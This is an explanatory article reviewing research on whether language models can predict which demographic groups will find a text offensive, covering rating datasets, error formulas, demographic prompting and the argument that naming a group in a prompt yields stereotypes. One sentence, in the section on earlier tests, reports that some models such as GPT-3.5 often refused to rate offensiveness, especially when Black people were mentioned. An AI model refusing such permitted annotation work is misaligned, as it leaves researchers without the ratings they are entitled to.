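# Can AI models predict which audiences will find a text offensive?

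## What it means to predict who will be offended

Offensive-language detection sorts texts by whether readers will object to them. For most of the field's history, each text has received a single label. Several people, called annotators, rate a comment, the majority vote becomes its label, and a classifier is trained to reproduce that label. This discards the disagreements among annotators, some of which correlate with the annotators' nationality, age, race or religion. Researchers now ask language models to estimate these differences by predicting how many people in a described audience would find a given text offensive.

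One English-language social media comment lists abortion and same-sex marriage alongside adultery and theft, and asks whether growing American support for the first two changes "God's law an iota". Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) showed the comment to annotators in eight world regions for *D3CODE*. Most annotators in North America, Latin America, the Arab countries and the Indian cultural sphere called it offensive, while most in Western Europe, Oceania, Sub-Saharan Africa and the Chinese cultural sphere did not. This split does not match the division between religious and secular societies, and the ratings do not show whether people objected to the theology or to the list. The audience is also distinct from the target group, meaning the people a text is about or attacks. Here the target group is gay, lesbian and bisexual people, but the annotators were not limited to that group.

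Moderators already use a crude form of such predictions. Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that the New York Times and the comment platform Disqus have used, gives each text a score between 0 and 1 for how likely an unspecified audience is to find it toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) compared these scores with the ratings of 17,280 Americans. Only half of the participants agreed about content that Perspective had scored as 90% likely to be toxic. Instagram's classifier, which nudges people to reconsider a harassing comment, caught 27% of the comments that most participants found toxic.

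Chatbot developers have a similar problem, because they train and test their systems on human judgements of what is safe to say. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had in-house safety experts and a diverse crowd judge 350 chatbot conversations. The expert label and the crowd's majority differed on 34% of them, nearly always because the expert saw a danger and the crowd did not. A developer cannot learn from either label which users would agree with the expert. Campaigns and advertisers would also like to estimate how an audience will react to a slogan before paying to test it on real people. A prediction does not settle what to do about it, and Davani and colleagues warn that a group's greater readiness to call content offensive does not by itself justify different moderation rules for that group.

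### Four things to predict

The question "will this audience be offended?" covers four different targets:

- One person's rating. A filter that hides comments from a particular user needs this.
- A group mean: the average rating a text would get from all members of a group, or the share of them who would object. An advertiser choosing between two slogans needs this.
- The full spread of ratings within a group. A moderator needs it to tell a text that mildly annoys everyone from a text that a tenth of readers find intolerable.
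- The difference between groups. A developer needs it to learn whether Indian users read a chatbot's replies differently from American ones.

A model can be accurate on any one of these and inaccurate on the others. Suppose 30% of a group would object to a text. If a model has only that figure, its best prediction for any member is "no objection", which will be wrong for about three in ten. Now suppose 28% of one group and 34% of another would object. A model that predicts 30% for both is close to each percentage but misses the difference between the groups, while a model that predicts 58% and 64% gets the difference right but overestimates both percentages by 30 points.

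In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) distinguish two kinds of error. A model may misjudge the text, which makes its predictions wrong for every group, or it may judge the text correctly but miss how a particular group differs from the others. They tested 23 models, both base models (trained only to predict text) and instruction-tuned ones (the same models after further training to follow instructions). Instruction tuning brought predictions closer to every group's ratings, but it did not make the models better at adjusting to a group named in the prompt.

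The level at which researchers score a prediction matters just as much, because demographic information can improve predictions for groups while barely changing those for individuals. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models predict individual annotators' verdicts, with and without the annotator's demographic profile, and scored the same predictions at three levels. For individuals, adding the profile raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on offensive verdicts and the accuracy on inoffensive ones) only from 0.587 to 0.589. The mean squared error fell from 0.263 to 0.230 for group means, and from 0.191 to 0.132 for the mean of all annotators.

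### The parts of a rating

Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting each rating into three parts:

y = c(x) + δ(x, z) + ε

Here x is the text and z is the annotator's demographic profile. The rating y is 1 if the annotator calls the text offensive and 0 otherwise. The baseline c(x) is the average rating from a broad, mixed population. The group deviation δ(x, z) is how far the average rating from people with profile z is above or below that baseline. The residual ε is whatever the other two terms don't explain, such as the annotator's own history and temperament, their mood that day, or a misclick. By construction, the residuals average zero among people who share a profile.

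If 30% of all annotators object to a text and 40% of a particular group do, the baseline is 0.30 and the group deviation is +0.10. A group member who objects has a rating of 1 and a residual of 0.60, while one who does not has a rating of 0 and a residual of −0.40. Both residuals are much larger than the group deviation. Some of this is unavoidable, because annotators must answer yes or no, so no individual rating can equal the group's average of 0.40.

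A model that ignores the group might predict 0.30, while a better model correctly predicts 0.40. The residuals in this group have a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. When the models are tested on single members, the better one has an expected squared error of 0.24 and the other 0.25, a difference that few experiments could detect. When they are tested on the average answer of 24 members, the residuals contribute only 0.24 ÷ 24 = 0.01, so the better model's expected squared error is 0.01, half the other's 0.02. In general, if the residuals are independent, averaging divides their contribution by the number of people averaged and leaves the group deviation unchanged. Wang and colleagues point out that this makes the contribution of demographic information easier to see without making the information more informative. The formula does not determine how large group deviations are, which has to be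 measured.

The group deviation in the formula depends on the text as well as the profile, so it is not a fixed amount of extra sensitivity for each group. In the collection that Wang and colleagues used, annotators from Japan called texts offensive less often than annotators did overall, but they could still rate a text about a historically sensitive subject above the baseline. A model that had learned only their overall tendency would wrongly predict a rating below the baseline for that text.

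The baseline depends on who is in the pool. About 71% of the annotators Kumar and colleagues recruited were White and not Hispanic. If this majority's mean differs from everyone else's by 10 percentage points on a text, the baseline is 2.9 points from the majority's mean and 7.1 points from the minority's. A model that only predicts the baseline will therefore look more accurate for the majority, even though the model itself is not biased.

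### The rating collections

Most of the research uses a few datasets in which many people rated the same texts and reported their demographic traits. Besides those already mentioned, the most widely used is POPQUORN. Pei and Jurgens (2023) compiled it in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, using a sample of raters that matched the US population in sex, age and race.

| Collection | Texts | Annotators | Scale | Ratings per text |
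|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN (offensiveness part) | 1,500 Reddit comments | 262 in the US | 1 to 5, "not offensive at all" to "very offensive" | 8.7 on average |
| DICES-990 | 990 chatbot conversations | 173 in the US and India | Unsafe: yes, no or unsure | 60 to 70 |
| DICES-350 | 350 chatbot conversations | 123 in the US, 104 after quality checks | Unsafe: yes, no or unsure | 123, or 104 after checks |
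| D3CODE | 4,554 social media comments | 4,309 in 21 countries | Five points, "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive" | At least 24, with three or more from each region |
| Kumar and colleagues | 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan | 17,280 in the US | Five points, "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic" | 5 |

What each collection can test depends largely on the number of ratings per comment, shown in the last column. Five ratings per comment give some information about the baseline. In a pilot where ten people rated each of 200 comments, Kumar and colleagues found that five ratings brought the running average within 10% of the ten-person average for 78% of the comments, while two ratings did so for only 37%. (This test was lenient because the five ratings were among the ten.) But five ratings are too few to estimate the average among women for a single comment, let alone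 among women over 60. Researchers can only estimate such group tendencies by pooling thousands of comments.

D3CODE covers many regions, but only about three people from each rated a given comment, so one annotator could decide a region's verdict on the "God's law" comment. POPQUORN's annotators mirror the US population, so few members of any minority rate a given comment. DICES-350 comes closest to measuring group means properly. Every annotator rated every conversation, and the 104 whom Aroyo and colleagues kept included 21 to 25 people from each of four racial or ethnic groups, plus 13 multiracial annotators.

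DICES, however, measures something broader than offence. Its annotators judged whether a chatbot's last reply was unsafe for any reason, including misinformation and bad advice. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human answers, reprints a typical item in which a user has said twice that all is well and the chatbot replies that the user doesn't have to talk to it. A person who marks that reply as unsafe is probably not offended by it.

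Ratings differ even when raters are asked about near-synonyms. Before their main survey, Kumar and colleagues asked separate groups what they look for in a comment that is "offensive", "hateful" or "toxic". Insults and demeaning language came up in 42–44% of the answers about "offensive" and 58–62% of those about "toxic". They chose "toxic" for the main survey because people interpreted it most broadly. Results from one dataset therefore apply only roughly to another.

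All of these collections are also deliberately weighted toward disputed or provocative material. Pei and Jurgens favoured borderline comments, Davani and colleagues took half of their items from comments likely to divide people and another 40% from comments that mention social groups, and the people who wrote the DICES conversations were trying to provoke the chatbot. This makes disagreement easier to study, but the rates of offence in these data can't be used to estimate the rates in an ordinary news feed.

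### From a prompt to a predicted distribution

The most common way to get a group prediction out of a language model is demographic prompting: telling the model to answer as, or for, a person with stated traits. Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, asked models how a person of a given gender, race, age, education and political affiliation would rate a text. This is perspective-taking, since the model estimates somebody else's judgement and does not give its own. Occhipinti and colleagues addressed the model as though it were the person. A prompt in that style might run:

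> You are a Black woman, 35 to 39 years old. You come across this comment on Reddit: [comment]. How offensive is it to you? (A) not at all, (B) slightly, (C) moderately, (D) quite, (E) very. Answer: (

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the prompt ends with an open bracket so that nearly all the probability falls on the five letters. Occhipinti and colleagues took the model's log-probability for each letter, exponentiated the five values and divided each result by their total. They treat the resulting shares, which add up to 1, as the predicted distribution of ratings in the group. To measure the effect of the profile, they ran the same prompt again without it.

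Beck and colleagues used open models and kept only the most likely label, which is a reasonable guess at one person's rating but discards the spread across labels. Wang and colleagues asked the model to state a yes or no for the individual annotator and to estimate the share of a broad population that would object. The stated share estimated the baseline better than the average of the model's yes-or-no answers across annotators.

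A model's answer probabilities are an uncertain guide to the share of people who would give each answer. They measure the model's uncertainty about the next letter, which may not match how opinion is spread in a population. Instruction tuning tends to concentrate the probability on fewer letters. On an index where 0 means all the probability is on one letter and 1 means it is spread evenly over five, the base models of Occhipinti and colleagues averaged 0.92 and the instruction-tuned ones 0.27. Separate calibration tests are needed to check whether a predicted 30% corresponds to 30% of real people. Predictions can also change with the prompt. Beck and colleagues, working with models of the GPT-3 generation, found that adding a profile changed more than 80% of the predicted labels in the most extreme cases, and that results varied widely with the phrasing.

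### Comparing two distributions

Once a model has produced a distribution, a researcher needs to measure how far it is from the human one. An example from Occhipinti and colleagues shows why comparing averages is not enough. Four men and four women rated a Reddit comment whose writer hopes that the courts will strike down certain laws and that old men in politics will stop telling women what to do with their bodies. On the rating scale, A means "not offensive at all" and E means "very offensive".

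| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the five points have the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the men's mean is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.375, and the women's is (0 + 0 + 0.5 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.375. The means are the same, but the women's ratings are more spread out. The men all chose points in the lower middle of the scale, while two women found the comment not at all offensive and one gave it the highest rating.

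The earth mover's distance registers this. It treats each distribution as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, counting the amount moved times the number of steps it travels. For ratings on an ordered scale with K points, the calculation is short. At each point k except the last, add up the shares at or below k in each distribution, giving P(k) and Q(k), and sum the absolute differences:

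EMD = |P(1) − Q(1)| + |P(2) − Q(2)| + … + |P(K−1) − Q(K−1)|

The running totals are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1 for the men and 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75 for the women. The differences are 0.5, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, which sum to 1.0. Equivalently, matching the men's ratings means moving half of the women's ratings one step, from A to B, and a quarter of them two steps, from E to C.

The largest possible distance is K − 1, when everyone in one group answers A and everyone in the other answers E. Dividing the distance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score, s = 1 − EMD ÷ (K − 1). For the men and women, the score is 1 − 1.0 ÷ 4 = 0.75. The score is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they are as far apart as possible. Unlike measures that treat the five options as unrelated categories, this score penalises a prediction of E more than a prediction of B when the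 truth is A.

For the same comment, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 put 46% of its probability on B and 28% on C when given a man's profile, and scored 0.91 on the measure against the men's ratings. When given a woman's profile, it put 84% on A and scored 0.67 against the women's ratings. Its implied mean for women was about 0.05, while the four women's ratings averaged 0.375. In effect, it predicted that women would find nothing offensive in a comment defending women, which was true of two of the four.

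With only four people per group, though, the reference is noisy. If one of the two women who answered A had answered E instead, the women's mean would have been 0.625. The earth mover's distance averages 0.97 across all possible ways of splitting the eight ratings into two groups of four, regardless of gender. The observed distance of 1.0 is almost exactly what chance would produce, so the example is no evidence that men and women in general read this comment differently.

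Averaging over hundreds of texts removes much of this noise, but not equally for all groups. In POPQUORN, many of the Black and Asian references consist of a single annotator. A single rating is one point on the scale, and a spread-out prediction can never match one point well, so a model may score worse on small groups because they have so few annotators. When Occhipinti and colleagues cut every group to one randomly chosen annotator per text, the gaps between groups narrowed. A few gaps reversed among base models, but the racial gaps among instruction-tuned models kept their direction.

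### Three positions

Researchers interpret these results differently. Some think models estimate a group's average reaction well because averaging removes the individual variation that demographics can't predict. Occhipinti and colleagues argue that, for offensiveness, naming a group in the prompt moves a model toward a stereotype of that group rather than toward its members' actual ratings. Others think models should base predictions on information about the individual, such as past ratings or stated values, instead of on demographic groups.

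## The case that models estimate a group's average reaction well

A researcher who wants to know what share of women would call a comment toxic has to estimate it, either by polling some women or by having someone guess. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fallback to Frontline* that people and language models are both making estimates when they guess. A woman's guess about what other women think can be further from the truth than a model's, even though she can draw on lived experience and the model cannot. That difference is why researchers usually treat a model's label as an inferior substitute for a human one.

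Amin and colleagues compare two ways of estimating a group mean. In direct annotation, group members say whether they find the text toxic, and the researcher averages their answers. In perspective-taking, a person or a model estimates what share of the group would find it toxic.

### The error formula

Suppose k people each estimate the group mean for one text, and a researcher averages their estimates. Amin and colleagues split the expected squared error of that average into three terms:

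error = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V ÷ k

The bias μ is how far the average estimate lies from the true group mean. The variance V measures how widely individual estimates scatter around that average. The correlation γ measures how strongly two people's errors are related after subtracting the bias. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are identical.

Adding more estimates doesn't reduce the squared bias. If people guess 10 points too low on average, the average of a thousand guesses will be precise but still 10 points too low. The last term shrinks as k grows, because independent errors cancel. The middle term sets a minimum for the variance, because people who share the same news, platforms and norms also share some of their errors, and those don't cancel.

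As a hypothetical example of how the terms trade off, suppose people guess 10 points too low on average, and their errors have a variance of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.2. One person's expected squared error is then 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.06. Now suppose a model guesses 15 points too high on average, but its errors are uncorrelated and have a variance of only 0.0015.

| Estimates averaged | People | Model |
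|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0600 | 0.0240 |
| 5 | 0.0280 | 0.0228 |
| 20 | 0.0220 | 0.0226 |
| No limit | 0.0200 | 0.0225 |

The model's guesses are more biased than people's, but they are much more accurate than one person's guess and slightly more accurate than the average of five people's. The average of twenty people's guesses is more accurate than the model's, however many times a researcher queries it. Amin and colleagues therefore predict that models will have the advantage when a project can afford only a few human answers per text, which is the usual case. If people instead rate the text directly and are a random sample of the group, their average rating is unbiased and its error keeps shrinking as raters are added, so with enough raters it will be more accurate than any guess.

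### Why guessing for another group may compound errors

Amin and colleagues divide the bias into two parts. Representation bias comes from picturing the wrong mix of people, and processing bias comes from poorly converting that picture into a number. In their example, an older person estimating how Generation Z would judge the slang word "slay" may think only of the few young people they know, and may also hear the word as violent when young people mean it as praise.

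Representation bias can arise only if the group is divided. Suppose half of a group belongs to a community in which 60% would object to a text, and half to one in which 20% would. The group average is 40%, but someone who mostly knows the first community and gives it 80% of the weight will estimate 52%. If both communities objected at the same rate, the wrong weights would not change the estimate.

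The two parts can reinforce each other, because the square of a sum contains a cross term:

μ² = (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab

Here a is the representation bias and b is the processing bias. Amin and colleagues describe men estimating how women judge harassment. The men may know too few of the women most sensitive to it, and they may start from their own higher threshold. If each mistake lowers the estimate by 0.1, the squared bias is 0.04, twice the 0.02 that the mistakes would contribute separately. If one raised the estimate by 0.1 and the other lowered it by the same amount, they would cancel.

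Amin and colleagues expect the two errors to have the same sign in people, because a person's social identity shapes both whom they know and how they judge. They argue that in a model, the wrong mix comes mainly from the text it was first trained on, while the conversion into a number depends on later training and on the prompt, so the two errors are less likely to have the same sign.

The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. People made larger errors when they estimated the other gender's reactions than their own gender's, while the model's error changed little between groups. But the study measured only the total bias, and a rise in either of its parts alone would also have increased the error. The increase was also smaller when men estimated women's reactions, the case Amin and colleagues use to illustrate the mechanism, than when women estimated men's.

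### The human benchmark

The comparison uses data from *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2025). An earlier study, *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Dutta and colleagues, 2023), asked Democrats, Republicans and independents whether people of the other affiliations would find a post offensive. That question treats each group as if its members all agreed. Duan and colleagues asked for a percentage, which allows for disagreement within the group.

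The study used 120 social media comments, half aimed at women and half at men, drawn equally from the least toxic, middle and most toxic thirds of a larger collection. In a pilot, 546 Americans each rated 24 comments on a five-point scale from "very healthy" to "very toxic". Every comment received at least 50 ratings from women and 50 from men, and the share of each gender that chose "toxic" or "very toxic" was treated as the true group mean. One comment calls an old man a "waste of oxygen", and 98% of women and 94% of men rated it toxic. Both groups were divided over another comment, which compares male circumcision with the cutting of girls; 53% of women and 36% of men rated it toxic.

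A separate group of 258 people then estimated these percentages without seeing any ratings. They saw the same definitions of toxicity as the pilot raters, picked a ten-point range and set an exact figure with a slider. Some estimated the percentages for women, some for men and some for both.

Duan and colleagues found that people were poor at estimating a group's average reaction. When every answer cost the same, averaging perspective-taking estimates gave a larger error than averaging the same number of direct ratings, at every budget they tried. The estimates varied less than the yes-or-no ratings but were much more biased. People guessed too low for comments that most of the group found toxic and too high for the rest. Their bias was smaller when they estimated for their own gender.

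Perspective-taking was worthwhile only when group members were hard to recruit. If a direct rating cost ten times as much as an outsider's guess, the guesses were more accurate on budgets of up to ten guesses, or one direct rating. Outsiders were less biased when they estimated for both genders at once, perhaps because the contrast made them think about the difference. On small budgets, the best results came from combining many outsiders' guesses with one to three direct ratings. An algorithm used the direct ratings to estimate and remove each outsider's typical bias.

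### How the models compared

Amin and colleagues gave language models the same task. They showed the model the comment and the definitions people had seen, then asked what percentage of a named gender would rate the comment toxic or very toxic. The model had to reply with a single number. The prompts described earlier instead address the model as though it were a group member. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) found support for asking for a percentage directly. In more than nine in ten matched comparisons, the percentage a model stated was closer to the split among human annotators than the share of yes answers in ten repeated queries.

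Amin and colleagues also recruited 97 non-binary participants, some to rate the comments and others to estimate how non-binary people would rate them. This part of the benchmark is weaker because each comment received only about 15 direct ratings from non-binary participants, compared with about 54 each from women and men. If 30% of a group would call a comment toxic, the share in a sample of 15 is typically off by 12 percentage points, compared with 6 for a sample of 54.

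A single estimate from any of the three GPT models in the main comparison had a lower average squared error than a single estimate from a human perspective-taker. This was true for all three genders, even when the person was estimating for their own gender. The models had less bias and far less variance. People underestimated how many group members would object, while some models overestimated it. Amin and colleagues calculate bias by averaging the signed errors over all the comments, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. A model that was 20 points too high on half of the comments and 20 points too low on the other half would have a reported bias of zero and an average squared error of 0.04.

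The models beat people's guesses partly because those guesses are a weak baseline. Duan and colleagues had already found them less accurate than direct ratings. In the more demanding comparison with direct ratings, one model estimate of women's reactions was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. If anything, the test favoured the women, since their ratings came from the same pool used to define the correct answer.

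For example, if 30% of a group would call a comment toxic, one member's yes-or-no rating has an expected squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 as an estimate of that share. The mean of five independent ratings has an expected squared error of 0.21 ÷ 5 = 0.042. A model that always answers 50% is off by 0.2, so its squared error is 0.04, slightly lower than the expected error for five raters but higher than the 0.035 for six.

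The same arithmetic shows that matching three to five ratings is a modest achievement, since it means a typical error of 20 to 26 points on this comment. A model that was off by only 10 points would match 21 ratings. The number of ratings a model can match also depends on how divided the group is. If only 2% of a group would object to a comment, one rating has an expected squared error of about 0.02. A model that is off by 20 points has about twice that squared error, so it is equivalent to only half a rating. Models therefore have the most to offer on texts that split a group, where a few ratings give a poor estimate.

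*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) formalizes this idea for surveys. It gives each model an effective sample size, the number of real respondents its simulated answers can stand in for, and uses that number to set how many simulated answers a confidence interval should use. Using more than that narrows the interval without adding information about the population.

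Averaging more estimates from one model did little in the toxicity data either, because a single estimate already had almost no variance. Averages of human estimates improved quickly at first and then levelled off. Amin and colleagues see this as a sign of errors that people share, but their method cannot show that. They simulated crowds by drawing answers independently from a fixed pool, so the variance of the average shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of answers drawn, and the error that remains is the pool's bias.

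Low error also does not prove that a model can tell groups apart. In Duan and colleagues' eight published example comments, the rates for women and men differ by only about 6 points on average, so a model that ignored gender could still come close to both. Amin and colleagues tested this ability separately and found that human perspective-takers outperformed several models at predicting how men's and non-binary people's reactions differ from one comment to the next.

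### Social norms outside toxicity

Models have done similarly well on everyday manners. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from 555 Americans of how appropriate 37 behaviours are in 15 settings, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. Each combination received about 40 ratings on a scale from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's estimates of the average American rating were off by 0.68 points on average. They were closer to the averages than any participant's own ratings. Three other models, limited to whole numbers like the participants, were more accurate than 96% to 99% of them.

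The participants, however, were giving their own opinions, not predicting an average. Strimling and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because people who judge what is appropriate are partly reporting what their society accepts. That is less plausible for offence, since a reader can be offended while knowing that most people would not be. Their result is best read as evidence that, for everyday manners, a model can estimate the average better than one person's direct rating does. It also concerns the American public as a whole, so it supports the claim that models estimate a broad population's average well but does not test smaller groups.

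### When reasoning makes estimates worse

Many recent models can reason at length before they answer. Amin and colleagues expected this to help at least sometimes, but it made several models' estimates considerably worse. They compared four models' estimates for non-binary people with the built-in reasoning mode on and off, then read the reasoning the models produced.

They call the main problem criterion drift. The model was supposed to estimate how many people would call a comment toxic, but as it reasoned it began to judge whether the comment met the definition of toxicity. In one case, Qwen3 32B, a model from Alibaba, confused the target of a comment containing the phrase "MEN ARE TRASH" with its audience. It reasoned that the phrase attacks men and that non-binary people are not men, so they are not its target. It predicted that 42% of non-binary people would find the comment toxic.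 The actual figure was 89%, and the small sample of raters can't explain a gap that large.

Reasoning tended to lower the models' estimates, which helped those that started too high. Non-binary raters found the comments toxic 63% of the time on average. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B predicted 79%, so lowering its estimate made it more accurate. Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.4 nano started at 61% and 59%, so the same shift made them less accurate. This kind of improvement is luck, since the model has not become better at judging what people think. Amin and colleagues describe their interpretation of the models' reasoning as preliminary.

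Experiments by Ni and colleagues suggest that how a model learned to reason matters more than whether it reasons. They compared ordinary chat models with models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which had further training on problems with a single checkable answer, such as mathematics. The tasks covered hate speech, emotion and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. On texts that divided the human annotators, the DeepSeek-R1 models came closer than the chat models to the human split in only 18% of matched comparisons. But the chat models did better in 70% of comparisons when told to think step by step than when they answered at once. Training a model to find one right answer may prepare it poorly for predicting how people disagree.

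The penalty appeared mainly on divisive texts. On a random sample, which included many texts that the annotators agreed about, the reasoning models were closer to the human split in 62% of comparisons. The models in these experiments also predicted the split among all annotators, not within a named group. What a model reasons about also matters. Wang and colleagues got better estimates from a fixed format in which the model first estimates how a broad crowd would split.

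### Steady and wrong

A model with low variance gives nearly the same answer each time, so it looks reliable even when it is wrong. Instruction tuning, which makes models' answers more consistent, may also make them more biased. Amin and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. In the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, instruction tuning cut the variance of the estimates from about 0.033 to 0.001, while the average bias rose from 0.009 to 0.098. The tuned versions still had lower error for a single estimate, but most of the remaining error was bias, which averaging estimates cannot remove.

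*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) documents a consistent error of this kind in 1.25 million news comments. When Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled a sample of them twice, only 2.4% of its toxicity flags changed. Yet it flagged 12% of the harmless comments that did not contain the word "you" and 51% of those that used "you" or a similar word four or more times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

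This habit produced a false finding about online conversation, because replies address people more often than opening comments do. Toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply according to Haiku's labels, but fell by 0.12 points according to the human labels. Haiku was giving its own verdict, not predicting a group's, so the experiment does not show that perspective-taking has the same flaw. It does show that a model's errors can vary with a feature of the text, and labelling more comments would then make a wrong conclusion look more certain without correcting it.

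Consulting several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Amin and colleagues got consistent, modest improvements by averaging models from different companies, though the best single model often still beat the average. In the study of social norms, the errors of every pair of models were positively correlated, with coefficients from 0.29 to 0.60. Three of the four models badly underestimated how acceptable it is to read in church, perhaps because their ratings reflected reading a novel rather than a hymn book. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same tendency on question-answering benchmarks, where models often gave the same wrong answer. More accurate models did so more often, so the best models may also be the least independent.

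Amin and colleagues accept the objection. Their formula counts bias in full, so a steady model does better only if its squared bias is smaller than the noise it avoids. They also warn that wide use of one such model could make its error the standard account of what a group thinks. They propose checking models against real ratings from each group and repeating the check periodically.

They also argue that a model's bias is easier to correct than a person's, since a researcher can change the prompt and retest the model within minutes. Adding definitions to the prompt generally reduced the error of the two open-weight GPT models they tested. But adding three example comments with their true percentages made GPT-5.1 worse. A researcher therefore needs human ratings to tell whether a new prompt has helped.

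Such checks can be small. Yue and Vance built a procedure that uses a model's labels to choose which comments people should rate, then uses those ratings to correct the model's figures. About a thousand human labels were enough to rule out the rise in toxicity with each reply that Haiku's labels had shown. Measuring overall agreement between model and human labels would not have been an adequate test, because Yue and Vance prove that a model's labels can agree very closely with people's and still show a steep rise or a steep fall.

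### When Amin and colleagues prefer human raters

Amin and colleagues recommend models when the group is broad, when the budget allows only a few ratings per text, or when the available raters are from outside the group. They prefer human raters for narrow, close-knit groups whose members know one another's views well, and for groups that appear rarely or mainly as stereotypes in a model's training text. They limit their claim to toxicity and chatbot safety, and advise against extending it to political or cultural questions without new tests.

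Their last condition applies however accurate the model is. When a decision affects a community, its members may have a right to be asked, even if a model could predict their average answer more precisely than a small panel could. For example, a platform writing rules about slurs might get a good estimate from a model and still owe the people those slurs attack a say in the rules.

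## The case that naming a group yields a stereotype

A model can come close to a group's average rating even if it ignores which group the prompt names. Researchers who distrust demographic prompting therefore measure how a model's ratings change when the prompt names a group. They argue that the change reflects what the model has learned to associate with the group, which may not match how the group's members rate texts.

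Comparing a group's deviation with the model's implied deviation makes this claim precise. The group's deviation is its mean minus the baseline, and the implied deviation is the model's prediction with the profile minus its prediction without it. If the group's mean is 0.05 above the baseline, adding the profile should raise the prediction by 0.05. An increase of 0.08 would exaggerate a real difference. If the group's mean equals the baseline, an increase of 0.05 would imply a difference that doesn't exist.

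### Earlier tests

Beck and colleagues tested 17 models on seven datasets covering toxicity, hate speech, sentiment and political stance. Two of the datasets came with the annotators' real profiles. On the toxicity dataset, adding those profiles to the prompt raised accuracy in predicting individual ratings from 43% to 44% for OpenAI's InstructGPT and from 42% to 45% for Meta's OPT-IML. Paraphrasing the instruction while keeping the profile changed 10% of InstructGPT's labels and 15% of OPT-IML's.

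The other five datasets had no profiles, so Beck and colleagues used profiles of the toxicity annotators instead. They prompted the model with five of these profiles for each text, one at a time, and took the majority prediction. On a set of news comments, this raised InstructGPT's accuracy from 76% to 79% and OPT-IML's from 58% to 64%. The profiles described people who had never rated those comments, so the improvement cannot come from matching the annotators. A majority vote over five slightly different prompts may be enough to explain it.

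*Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models' predictions with the POPQUORN ratings of offensiveness and politeness. When the prompt included no demographic profile, the predictions were closer to White annotators' average ratings than to Black or Asian annotators' on both tasks. Part of this gap is probably due to the small number of Black and Asian annotators who rated each text.

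Naming a race in the prompt had no consistent effect. It brought GPT-3.5 closer to Black annotators' offensiveness ratings and made no difference for GPT-4, but it made both models worse at predicting Black annotators' politeness ratings. Some models, including GPT-3.5, often refused to rate offensiveness, especially when the prompt mentioned Black people.

### What a profile changes

Occhipinti and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence for the stereotype position. Their 23 models had between 4 and 70 billion parameters and were all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. The models rated Reddit comments for offensiveness, workplace emails for politeness and tweets for intimacy. Each profile named one or two traits from gender, age, race and education. For every text and group, they scored the model's prediction with and without the profile against the same human ratings,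 using the similarity score s described earlier:

Δs = s(with profile) − s(without profile)

A positive Δs means that the profile brought the model closer to the group it named by this measure, but the model's mean rating can still move further from the group's. On the earlier comment about laws and women's bodies, the largest Llama model scored about 0.64 against the four women's ratings without a profile and 0.67 with the profile for a woman, so Δs was about +0.03. The profile also moved the model's mean rating from 0.62 to 0.05, while the women's mean was 0.375. The model went from overestimating the women's mean to underestimating it by more, and the score still rose because two of the women had chosen A.

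Across the three tasks, models given no profile matched White annotators best. The average gap between White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. On a five-point scale, the smaller gap is equivalent to moving 19% of the probability one step further from Black annotators' ratings. Every model also matched college-educated annotators best, but the gaps between men and women were below 0.01.

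These defaults were weaker for offensiveness alone. The racial gap in the instruction-tuned models fell to 0.023, and three of the 12 models did not show it. The education result reversed, and nine of the 12 models most closely matched annotators who had a high-school education or less. The common summary that models rate like White college graduates therefore describes politeness ratings better than offensiveness ratings.

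Adding a profile improved 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, it helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two, so the average effect was close to zero. But profiles brought these models closer to White annotators and to men, and moved them away from women and from Black and Asian annotators.

The losses were largest on offensiveness, where Δs was −0.035 for both women and Asian annotators, −0.074 for Black annotators and −0.087 for Black women. The figure for Black annotators is equivalent to moving 30% of the probability one step further from their ratings. Someone who wants to know how Black readers will react would do better to give these models no profile. No such loss appeared on politeness for any of these groups, and on intimacy only the Black profile had a reliable negative effect (−0.018).

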